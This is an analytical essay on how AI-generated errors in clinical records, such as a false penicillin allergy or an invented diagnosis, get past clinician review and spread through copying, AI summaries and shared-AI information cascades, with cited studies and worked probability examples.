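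AI drafts save clinicians little time that they could spend on checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports on research at New York University in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7% of the response time, a reply without a draft takes a little under five minutes. An extra 20 seconds of checking would cancel the saving, and an extra 3 minutes would make the reply take about 2 minutes and 40 seconds longer than it would have without a draft.

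Physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would need to write the replies themselves, according to research described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, comparing AI-generated replies with real ones.

AHRQ finds it ironic that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' work, when clinicians may get that benefit only by reviewing the output less carefully.

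A hurried clinician can also ignore the draft and write the reply herself. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden. If time pressure leads clinicians to abandon drafts that need a lot of editing, it could reduce the number of AI errors they accept. Its overall effect would then depend on how many clinicians stop using the drafts and how many send them with less checking.

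### Deadlines, workload, interruptions and fatigue

Pathologists rarely work against a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, and that sleep, mood and relations with colleagues also affect their stress. These pressures affect different parts of the decision to accept an AI's output.

| Source of pressure | What it does to a check |
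|---|---|
| A deadline for one case | Rules out any check that takes longer than the time allowed |
| A heavy workload | Makes each minute more valuable, so only more serious errors justify a check |
| Interruptions | Make the check take longer, or leave it half finished |
| Fatigue | Lowers the chance that the check finds the error |

Unlike a pathologist with ten seconds per image, a clinician with a heavy workload can choose where to spend her time. If the doctor with 40 drafts has only one hour to check them, she can spend most of it on the 20 that involve a drug or a test result and glance at the others. The countdown experiments may therefore overstate the effect of a heavy workload. They may also understate it, because a countdown lasts for seconds, whereas a heavy workload can last all day and tire the clinician.

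Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected automation bias in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, so interruptions may matter less than one would expect. One experiment cannot settle the question, but this result counts against the confident claim that complex tasks make automation bias more likely.

The case about fatigue rests mostly on argument. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) reason that tired clinicians in understaffed hospitals use automation as an easy way to save mental effort. They add that automation can itself tire clinicians if it sends too many alerts or requires checks that feel like rubber-stamping. On this view, a doctor who has to check 40 drafts a day will probably check the last one less well than the first. The argument is plausible, but they offer no new data to support it.

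The common claim therefore holds best in the narrow case where a person has little time and the AI's answer is already on the screen. Even there, the effect was large among members of the public solving puzzles but small among pathology experts. It is still reasonable to expect the claim to hold for heavy workloads and fatigue, but the time-limit experiments did not test either.

Time pressure may matter more for generated notes and messages than these experiments suggest. The pathologists and the puzzle solvers had all the information they needed on the screen, and they judged a single figure or recommendation. A doctor who reviews a note has to remember what the patient said or look it up elsewhere, which is easy to skip when she is in a hurry.

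## How does a wrong output pass from one clinician to the next?

Once a clinician signs a note that contains an AI error, colleagues may copy the error, an AI tool may repeat it in a summary, and other clinicians may base decisions on it. Researchers have studied these steps separately, mostly using text and advice from people. No study appears to have followed an AI error through a network of clinicians and counted how many passed it on.

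### One false allergy in six documents

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man sees his family doctor about a cough and mentions that his daughter is allergic to penicillin. The ambient scribe's draft note lists the allergy as his. The doctor reads the lines about the cough closely, skims the rest and signs. Two months later, a nurse at the practice checks the man's blood pressure and copies the allergy into her note. When the man needs a hip replacement, the doctor has an AI tool summarise his chart and writes a referral letter from the summary. The surgical team avoids its usual antibiotic and mentions the allergy in the discharge letter.

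| Document | What it contains | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe's draft | "Allergies: penicillin" | The scribe |
| Signed note | "Allergies: penicillin" | The family doctor |
| Nurse's note | "Allergies: penicillin" | The nurse |
| AI chart summary | "Penicillin allergy, recorded in two notes" | Two clinicians |
| Referral letter | "He is allergic to penicillin" | The family doctor |
| Discharge letter | "Penicillin allergy, so we used an alternative antibiotic" | The hospital |

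After the family doctor signs, no later reader can tell that the allergy entry came from the AI scribe. When the hospital's discharge letter repeats the allergy, she may take this as confirmation, although the hospital got it from her own letter.

The patient could stop the error at several points, because staff routinely ask about allergies before giving drugs. But if he says he has none, they have to weigh his answer against five documents. He would be less able to correct other errors, such as an invented scan result from ten years ago.

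Copying makes one source look like several, which matters because independent agreement is strong evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin. A clinician asks them all and records the allergy for 90 of the 100 who have it and, by mistake, for 45 of the 900 who don't. A recorded allergy is then correct in 90 of 135 cases, or 67%. If a second clinician independently questions those 135 patients and makes errors at the same rates, she records the allergy for 81 of the 90 and about 2 of the 45. An allergy that both recorded is correct about 97% of the time. If she copies the first clinician's entry instead, a later reader still sees two matching notes, but the allergy is correct only 67% of the time.

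A scribe's note can also leave out a real allergy. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues describe, the clinician asked about allergies, the patient answered, and the clinician prescribed a drug, but the scribe's note did not mention allergies. Omitting a real allergy could be more dangerous than recording a false one, because a later prescriber might give the patient the drug that harms him. Another scribe in the same audit recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the clinician had only arranged it. A colleague who reads that note has no reason to check whether the test still needs doing.

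### How many errors survive three readers

The next figures are also illustrative. Suppose three clinicians read the false line one after another and each has a 30% chance of catching it. The share of such errors that survives all three is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

or 34%. Now suppose the second and third clinicians trust the first one's signature and catch only 10%. The share that survives is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

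or 57%. The first clinician alone would let 70% through. Two more careful readers cut that by half, whereas two trusting ones cut it by less than a fifth. It would take about seven readers who catch 10% to do the work of two who catch 30%.

A catch rate of 30% is realistic, since the primary care physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients caught about a third of the errors. The 10% rate is only an assumption. Later readers might catch fewer errors partly because they trust the note, but they also have less to check it against. The nurse never heard the man mention his daughter, so even a nurse who distrusted the note would have to ask him again.

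### What physicians remove before they sign

The first reader's review matters most in this calculation, and a trial from October 2026 measured what such a review removes. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff either assembled the document from templates, as usual, or edited a draft written by an LLM. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with LLM drafts.

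Physicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. This may be because a physician who knows the case notices an extra statement, whereas an expanded abbreviation appears where she expects to find something. If her shorthand "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, becomes "multiple sclerosis", the sentence still reads like a normal medical history.

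This difference also means that extra readers help less than the average survival rate would lead one to expect, because they tend to overlook the same errors as the first reader. Of the 44 errors, 20 survived, or 45%. If every error had a 45% chance of surviving each reader, three equally good readers would let through about 9%. But the additions had an 18% chance of surviving and the wrong expansions a 73% chance. After three readers, fewer than 1% of the additions would remain, compared with 38% of the expansions, so about 20% of all the errors would survive.

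Physicians as careful as those in the trial would probably have removed the false penicillin allergy, because it is an unsupported addition. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the physicians' final records as seriously consequential, which is somewhat reassuring, but with only 58 LLM-assisted cases, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Frequent editing also doesn't show that a review was thorough, since physicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in place.

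Documents written with AI can still be better than those clinicians write alone. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors judged summaries without knowing which ones AI had generated. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinician-written ones. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes in which those physicians wrote with an LLM's help scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for those they wrote without it.

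A hospital that adopts such a tool may therefore have fewer errors in its records overall. But a faithful summary can still repeat an error that is already in the record. If the chart contains the false penicillin allergy, an AI summary that includes it matches the chart, and a doctor who compares the two will approve it.

Some errors get past review. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found AI scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses.

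### How much of the record is copied text

Medical records contain a great deal of copied text, so an error in a signed note has many opportunities to spread. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covers every note that staff of the Penn Medicine health system in Pennsylvania wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million notes on almost 2 million patients. The researchers counted text as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record.

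By this measure, 50.1% of all the text was duplicated. A little over half of the duplicated text matched an earlier note by the same author, and 45.9% matched a note by someone else. About 23% of all the text in these records (45.9% of 50.1%) therefore repeated another person's writing. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020.

Even with the complete record, the researchers could not always tell where a passage originated. They assumed that the source was the most recent note containing the same words. If the nurse copied the doctor's text in March and copied it again from her own note in May, the method would attribute the May text to the nurse, although the doctor wrote it. A clinician who looks back through a chart has the same problem and no software to search the chart.

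Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to badly designed record systems, in which each visit needs a new document and old notes quickly drop out of sight. They estimate that a physician who sees ten patients in a day would have to read about 85 pages, spread over 691 notes, to know the patients' full records. Copying a fact into the latest note keeps it where colleagues will see it, whether or not it is true. If the family doctor learns that the recorded allergy is wrong and corrects her own note, the copies in the nurse's note and the hospital's letters remain. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copied errors can become impossible to correct because there are so many copies and clinicians have no way to mark them as wrong.

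The study measured duplicated text, so it does not show how often a copied statement is false. Some of the matches between authors may come from shared templates. But the method misses paraphrases and anything shorter than ten words, so it would miss "Allergies: penicillin" unless the nurse had copied the surrounding lines too. The study also covers a single health system before LLM scribes came into wide use. Scribes could reduce copying because they draft each note from a new conversation, but tools that draft from the chart could increase it. Those tools also reword what they repeat, which makes the repetition harder to detect.

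### When one AI system summarises another's text

In the invented case, an AI tool turns two notes into a chart summary. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran the closest test of this step in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They inserted unsupported diagnoses into real records of 300 hospital admissions that predated LLMs, then checked whether an LLM repeated them.

One model reworded a passage in a note, then wrote a second version that added a diagnosis, described only as a possibility. Another model read the whole record, once with each version, and each time wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers counted the diagnosis as passed on if it appeared only in the summary of the record to which it had been added. The records were otherwise identical, so this comparison isolates the effect of the added diagnosis fairly well.

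The main model passed on 24.6% of the inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the unrelated ones. The summaries left out most of the inserted diagnoses, so summarising can remove errors as well as spread them. Summaries might keep allergies more often than tentative diagnoses, because clinicians usually want allergies included, but this experiment did not test that.

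Almost all the diagnoses that got through were still described only as possibilities in the summary, but they could affect care. A clinician among the researchers examined 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the insertions were diagnoses the record did not support. Seven of these 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. General measures of summary quality did not detect the problem, so a hospital that monitored only average quality would probably miss it.

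In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries to the records. The next model's summaries became slightly but consistently worse, whereas the same amount of copied human text had little effect. Quality did not fall when an AI system reworded human notes but kept their content. The harm therefore came from the content of the AI summaries, so making a tool write more like a clinician would not prevent it.

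No clinician in either experiment read the text before it passed from one model to the next. The results show that a model can pass on an error, but not how often a clinician reviewing the summary would miss it.

### How earlier notes and advice shift a colleague's judgment

An error in the record does harm mainly when it changes what the next clinician does. Large-scale evidence shows that a few words in a record can be associated with different decisions. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits from 2011 to 2018 by patients with heart failure who came to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

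Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a short reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, this entry mentioned heart failure as well as breathlessness. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between patients and between physicians.

| Outcome | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot in the lung | 8.8% | 13.4% |
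| Average time to the test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row suggests that patients in both groups were about equally likely to have a clot, but physicians tested about a third fewer patients when the entry mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues conclude that physicians may have anchored on heart failure, which delayed the diagnosis of some clots.

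The evidence for less testing is much stronger than the evidence for delayed diagnosis. Only about 4,400 visits had an entry that mentioned heart failure, and emergency department clinicians diagnosed a clot in about two patients (0.05% of those visits, before adjustment).

The nurse's words also may not have caused the difference. Patients who mentioned their heart failure at triage probably mentioned it to the physician too. The nurse may have noticed signs missing from the data, such as swollen legs. Even if the words did have an effect, they were true, since every patient in the study had heart failure. A false diagnosis in the same place could mislead physicians more, or they might notice that it conflicts with the rest of the record.

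A colleague's explicit recommendation may influence a clinician more than a phrase in a triage entry. In an experiment published in 2017, 96 neurologists in Spain read about a 40-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who had taken interferon for three years. She had recently recovered from some leg weakness and bladder trouble. Her scan showed no new damage and her examination was unchanged. While her neurologist was away, a colleague who specialised in the disease had advised her to switch to fingolimod, a drug that guidelines at the time reserved for patients whose disease was progressing. The participants had to either support the switch or continue with interferon.

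Of the 96 neurologists, 75 (78%) followed the colleague in supporting the switch, including 69% of multiple sclerosis specialists and 83% of general neurologists, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who followed the colleague saw more patients with the disease, an average of 22 a week compared with 12. The researchers suggest that mental fatigue from a heavy caseload may be responsible, but they did not measure fatigue, and neurologists who followed the colleague spent about as long on the case as those who did not.

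The experiment had no group that read the case without the colleague's recommendation, so nobody knows how many of the 78% of neurologists who chose fingolimod did so because of it. The woman's new symptoms, and her worry about them, might have persuaded some to try a stronger drug. The result does show that most of these neurologists were willing to endorse advice that went against the guidelines, and it fits with herding. But the experiment involved only one earlier opinion, whereas the surgeon in the allergy case seems to have several.

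### A false diagnosis that reached a patient

At least one AI error is known to have spread beyond the document where it began. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a man in London who was invited to a diabetic screening appointment although he did not have diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, that falsely stated he had diabetes and suspected heart disease.

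According to the essay *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention. The summary listed medicines with doses and named its source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road". When he came for a routine blood test the day after the letter arrived, a nurse questioned the diabetes entry and went through his notes with him.

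According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, an NHS representative said that the member of staff reviewing the summary noticed the error and began to correct it, but became distracted and saved the original version. The catch rates in the arithmetic above should therefore count only errors that a reader both notices and corrects.

The case also differs from the invented one in two ways. First, the invitation seems to have followed from the diagnosis in the record, with no sign that another clinician had considered it and agreed. The error spread through an administrative process, which doesn't require herding. Second, the summary still had a label naming Annie as its author, so the nurse and the patient could see where the false statements came from. They might have found the diagnosis harder to dismiss if the label had named the family doctor instead.

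A single case cannot show how common such errors are. This one was discovered because a healthy man received a letter that made no sense to him. A false allergy in a patient's record would not produce such a letter, and a patient who is given a different antibiotic because of it may never find out why.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's own mistake

Clinicians can also pass an error to the AI and get it back as what looks like independent support. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot about a patient, adds that she suspects a muscle strain, and asks for its assessment. If the chatbot lists a muscle strain because she mentioned it, she may think she has a second opinion when the chatbot has only repeated hers. AHRQ notes that people may examine an AI output less thoroughly when it supports what they already suspect.

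In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clinician's input changes an AI's recommendations, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first gave an assessment from the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

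With an expert's list, the share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three matching next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers compared each version with its own earlier answers, so agreement that would have occurred anyway cannot explain the increase.

They also gave the models lists from a supposedly inexperienced clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The models then included the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. An expert's list raised the rate by an average of 20.4 points, though some of that gain is repetition, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. Withholding all of one's ideas from a model would still be a poor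 rule, because clinicians' ideas are often right.

Independent clinicians had judged some of the inexperienced clinician's next steps potentially harmful. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to death, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The answers varied from run to run. Averaged over all the versions, the models repeated 32.1% of these steps, but they repeated only 5.3% in more than half of 20 runs. A clinician who asks once cannot tell whether the model would usually give that answer.

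Lopez and colleagues call this effect content steering. It is harder to notice than flattery because the clinician's ideas appear as part of the model's own analysis, without any explicit agreement. The experiments did not test whether clinicians become more confident as a result, so they support only the first half of the loop. Newer models may be harder to steer, but the large differences among the models tested suggest that a clinician would need to know how her own tool behaves.

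The loop could also involve several people. A hospital pharmacist might ask a chatbot which antibiotic suits a man with a penicillin allergy. The chatbot would name an alternative and give the allergy as the reason. If the pharmacist pasted that answer into the record, the next reader would find one more document that mentions the allergy, even though neither the pharmacist nor the chatbot had asked the patient about it.

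### The slower route through training data

Errors can also spread beyond a single patient's record. A clinical tool that searches the medical literature can retrieve a false statement from a published article and present it with a genuine reference. Developers may also train new models on records that older models helped to write.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this second possibility in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a language model on real clinical text and had it generate new text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on that generated text, and repeated the process for four generations. When they started with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the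 sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The rate of false reassurance, in which a model produces a reassuring report despite a dangerous finding, tripled to 40%.

Rare findings disappear because each model mainly reproduces what is common in its training data, which leaves even fewer rare examples for training the next model. He and colleagues describe how this could begin. AI-assisted reports on a patient with a small collapsed area of lung repeatedly state that there are no acute findings, and a later model trained on those reports learns that such images are normal. A clinician who relies on the later model would then make omission errors.

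The simulation is deliberately extreme, because every generation after the first learned only from generated text that nobody had corrected. Developers can also train on real data. He and colleagues found that doing this while filtering out poor-quality text largely preserved the variety of findings, but generating more text did not help. One false penicillin allergy would make no difference to a model trained on millions of records. The danger at this scale comes from errors that many records share, such as the same subtle finding missing from thousands of reports.

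## When do clinicians who share an AI system stop correcting its errors?

When many clinicians use the same AI system, one error can reach all of them. In formal models, a group stops correcting such errors once its members believe the AI is at least as accurate as their own judgment. Each member then follows the AI, and a colleague who reads the record finds matching opinions that all come from one source. The human data behind the most relevant model concern news stories rather than patients.

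### How a cascade starts without AI

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the theory of information cascades. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains its simplest version, in which people choose between two options one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not the evidence they had.

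Suppose several clinicians examine the same swollen calf in turn, and each writes "clot" or "no clot" in the record. Before anyone examines the calf, a clot is as likely as not, and each clinician's own examination gives the right answer 70% of the time. An examination that suggests a clot multiplies the odds of a clot by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. One that suggests no clot divides them by the same number.

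1. The first clinician has only her own examination to go on. It suggests a clot, so she writes "clot".
2. The second clinician can infer what she found. If his examination also suggests a clot, he writes "clot". If it suggests no clot, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. The third clinician reads "clot" twice. The first entry certainly reflects a finding and the second probably does, so together they put the odds of a clot at about 3 to 1. If her own examination suggests no clot, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, which still favours a clot. She therefore writes "clot" whatever she finds.
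4. The fourth clinician knows this, so he learns nothing from her entry. He is in the same position as she was and also writes "clot", as does everyone after him.

If the first two entries differ, they cancel out and the third clinician starts afresh. A cascade has begun after two entries in 79% of cases and after four in 96%. With q for the accuracy of one clinician's examination, the chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is

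q(1 + q) ÷ 2(1 − q + q²) = (0.7 × 1.7) ÷ (2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.75

The group is therefore right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than a clinician working alone. If 11 clinicians pooled their findings and went with the majority, they would be right 92% of the time. Everyone in the cascade behaves sensibly, but the later clinicians' findings never enter the record.

A cascade is also fragile, because a hundred matching entries may rest on the findings of two people. Suppose the group learns of one more finding against a clot, as reliable as a single clinician's examination. The odds of a clot fall from 3:1 to 1.3:1, and the next clinician whose own examination suggests no clot will say so. A more skilled clinician who joins later can also break the cascade.

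### Medical fashions

Bikhchandani, Chandra and colleagues (2001), in *The Economics of Iatroepidemics and Quakeries*, used the theory to explain why a treatment can be standard in one place and rare in another. Across similar towns in Vermont, for example, the chance of having one's tonsils removed ranged from 7% to 70%. Differences in income, illness and patients' wishes did not seem to explain such gaps.

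The paper contrasts yes-or-no decisions with decisions about how much of a drug to prescribe. A cardiologist who doubts the value of an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, sees that three equally competent colleagues have ordered one in similar cases. He orders one too, because three opinions outweigh his own, and nobody learns of his doubts. Yes-or-no decisions can therefore get stuck on the wrong choice. A doctor who thinks her colleagues prescribe too high a dose can choose one between theirs and the one she had in mind. Her colleagues see the lower dose, infer that she has doubts, and reduce their own doses slightly, so doses should drift towards the best value.

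The evidence for this contrast is suggestive. Hospitals differed more in how often they performed heart procedures than in how often they prescribed drugs for high blood pressure, but the figures come from different surveys and different patients. After the Vermont Medical Society showed physicians how much tonsillectomy rates varied, the rates fell by 32% relative to a comparison group, mostly within a year. Such a quick response to new information fits a fragile cascade, but Bikhchandani, Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they cite were not formal experiments. Rates may also have fallen because some physicians disliked being outliers.

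Doctors can also treat patients the way nearby colleagues do for reasons unrelated to cascades. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2010) analysed more than 500,000 hospital stays by heart patients in Florida in *Geographic variations in a model of physician treatment choice with social interactions*. Younger patients were less likely to have invasive treatment at hospitals with a larger share of older patients, for whom such treatment is riskier. The physicians there may have had less chance to learn the procedures from one another, or they may have wanted to conform, partly because US courts often judge a doctor against local practice. Burke and colleagues note that the evidence cannot neatly separate these two explanations.

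When the group is wrong, doctors who imitate colleagues because they trust the colleagues' evidence should stop once better evidence appears, but doctors who imitate them for safety may not. The neurologists who endorsed a colleague's advice that went against guidelines could have had either motive.

### Adding an AI that everyone sees

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI signal to the cascade model. Their model describes social media users who judge whether a news story is true after seeing an AI's verdict and earlier users' judgments. The mathematics also applies to clinicians who see the same suggested diagnosis.

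Let a be the AI's accuracy and q the accuracy of one clinician's examination. Suppose the AI answers "no clot" but the first clinician's examination suggests a clot. The odds in favour of the AI's answer are then

[a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

These odds are above 1 whenever a is greater than q, so a rational clinician follows the AI. If the two are equally accurate, the evidence is balanced, and Lu and colleagues assume that she sides with the AI. She also writes the AI's answer when her examination supports it, so her entry matches the AI whatever she found. The second clinician therefore learns nothing from her entry. He has only the AI's answer and his own examination, just as she did, so he follows the AI too, as does everyone after him. Lu and colleagues call this condition the Gateway.

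Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and clinicians are right 70% of the time. The odds that the AI's answer is correct are 9 to 1, and one contrary examination lowers them only to 3.9 to 1, so a clinician working alone would still accept the answer. Three contrary examinations would lower the odds to 0.7 to 1, which favours the opposite answer. Three clinicians who compared their findings could therefore correct an error that each would have accepted alone. If they only read one another's conclusions, they don't learn that all three had evidence against the AI.

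If an AI is right 60% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are only 1.5 to 1, so a single contrary examination outweighs it. If the first clinician's examination supports the AI, the odds rise to 3.5 to 1 and everyone else follows the AI, whatever their own examinations show. If her examination contradicts the AI, she writes the opposite answer. If the second clinician's examination also contradicts the AI, the group abandons the AI's answer for good. If his supports the AI, the two findings cancel out and the third clinician starts where the first did.

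When the AI is wrong, each examination has a 70% chance of contradicting it. If x is the chance that the group eventually corrects the error, then

x = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3x), so x = 0.49 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.62

When the AI is right, each examination has only a 30% chance of contradicting it. The group then wrongly overturns its answer in 0.09 ÷ 0.79, or about 11%, of cases and keeps it in 89%. The AI is right 60% of the time, so the chance that the group ends up with the right answer is

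0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.62 ≈ 0.78

The table compares this with other AIs, again for clinicians who are right 70% of the time.

| Accuracy of the AI | Consensus is right | AI errors that the group corrects | Right AI answers that the group overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | – | – |
| 60% | 78% | 62% | 11% |
| 72% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

If a hospital replaced the 60% tool with the 72% one, its clinicians' consensus would become less accurate. The new tool is just accurate enough that clinicians would follow it instead of their own findings, and losing those combined findings would reduce accuracy more than the better tool would raise it. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes the same effect without AI, in which public information only slightly better than each person's own can leave the group worse off.

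The group does best with the 90% tool, even though the clinicians correct none of its errors. If they treated it as less reliable than themselves, they would correct 62% of its errors but also overturn 11% of its right answers, and the consensus would be right only 86% of the time. By this calculation, always following an AI gives the better average result once the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. If leaving an AI error in place does five times as much harm as overturning a right answer, that threshold rises to 96%.

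The loss of independent evidence also misleads anyone who counts opinions. Suppose ten clinicians agree with the AI, which is right 90% of the time. Someone who treats them as ten independent opinions, each right 70% of the time, multiplies the odds by 2.33 ten times and gets about 4,800 to 1. The true odds are 9 to 1, because only the AI's answer counts as evidence. A hospital that checked the AI against its clinicians' final diagnoses would find perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that the AI never errs.

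### What people believe about the AI

Real people don't know exactly how accurate an AI is, so whether they follow it depends on how accurate they think it is. Lu and colleagues studied this using data from an earlier experiment. In each of its 480 sequences, 11 participants judged a news story one after another. The AI was right 75% of the time, while participants working alone were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Rational participants who knew these figures would all have followed the AI.

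Most participants did not give the AI's verdict as much weight as their own impression. On average they gave it about half as much, so participants as a whole stayed below the point at which a group stops correcting errors. But about 20% belonged to a subgroup that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. If one of them goes first, her judgment repeats the AI's verdict, and those who follow may mistake it for an independent opinion.

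Participants also gave the AI's verdict more weight when they saw it before forming their own impression. It then counted as much as about six earlier participants' judgments, compared with about 3.5 when they saw it afterward.

Clinicians may be closer to the threshold than these participants were. The pathology experts who estimated tumour cells gave the AI's figure less weight than their own first estimate when they had no time limit, but almost equal weight when they had ten seconds per image. The comparison is loose because weighing the AI's advice in a numerical estimate differs from weighing it in a yes-or-no judgment, but it suggests that a busy department could cross the threshold even if a quiet one would not.

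The threshold also depends on the subject. If a surgeon is right only 55% of the time on a question outside surgery, an AI that is right 60% of the time outweighs her judgment. A specialist in that subject who is right 70% of the time would still correct the AI. The same error could persist among surgeons even if it disappears among those specialists.

Overestimating an AI's accuracy does the most harm when the AI is inaccurate. Lu and colleagues simulated people who were right 70% of the time and used an AI that was right 55% of the time. Their consensus was right about 55% of the time when they believed the AI was more accurate than they were, and about 77% of the time when they knew its true accuracy.

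### When people stop checking because others have stopped

In the models described so far, clinicians still examine the patient, although their findings may not reach the record. A group can also lose this evidence because its members stop looking for it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer unchecked, and verifying it. They learned how reliable the AI was from their own experience and, in some versions, from one another.

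Biswas measured overreliance as an average score, counting 1 each time someone accepted a wrong answer unchecked, 0.5 each time they accepted a partly correct one unchecked, and 0 for everything else. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, overreliance was about 0.30 among people who learned from their peers' experience. Their opinions of the AI became more alike, but on average they relied on it no more than before. It made little difference whether everyone had a similar number of contacts or a few people had many.

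The result changed when people could see their peers accepting answers unchecked, which made them more inclined to do the same. Overreliance rose to about 0.51, and the share of tasks on which people verified the AI's answer fell from 29% to less than 1%. Verification declined gradually, with no tipping point, so a real department might not notice.

Biswas did not fit the simulation to real data, so its figures are not estimates for hospitals. Biswas also assumed that seeing others skip the check makes skipping it more attractive. The simulation therefore cannot show that people behave this way, only how far the habit could spread if they do. Clinicians may see less unchecked use than the simulated people did, because a signed note looks the same whether or not anyone verified it. They are more likely to learn that colleagues skip the check by watching them work or hearing them talk.

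Influential colleagues could also affect overreliance. In another version of the simulation, people adopted their contacts' opinions of the AI instead of learning from their experiences. When the best-connected people began with little trust in the AI, overreliance fell from about 0.30 to 0.27. A sceptical senior doctor might similarly reduce a team's overreliance, though the simulated effect was small.

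### How well the models fit clinical work

The cascade model assumes that people have independent evidence, see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, choose between two options, and never learn the outcome. Clinical work only partly meets these conditions, and some of the differences make a cascade less likely while others make it worse.

Many clinical decisions allow more than two answers. When a choice can vary continuously, like a dose or an estimate of risk, even a small doubt can change it, and colleagues can detect the change. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out an exception in Banerjee's 1992 model, where people choose from a continuous range but gain nothing unless they choose exactly the right value, so they copy an earlier choice instead of adjusting it. Adding a few options doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a clinician can treat, not treat, or take a middle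 course, and the harm grows with the square of the distance from the right choice, with a fully wrong choice counting as 1. If her examination is right 70% of the time, following it causes an average harm of 0.30, whereas the middle course always causes a harm of 0.25. She takes the middle course whatever she found, so her colleagues learn nothing from her decision. A vague entry such as "clot unlikely, review if worse" can hide a clinician's findings in the same way.

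Medical notes usually record findings as well as conclusions, which is a strong safeguard. If clinicians can read one another's findings, evidence accumulates and the group eventually settles on the right answer. In the opening case of the invented scan, the urgent-care doctor recorded only her conclusion. If she had also recorded the swelling, the surgeon would have known that two examinations pointed to a clot. The safeguard is weaker when AI also drafts the findings, because an AI scribe that invents a normal examination adds false evidence to the record.

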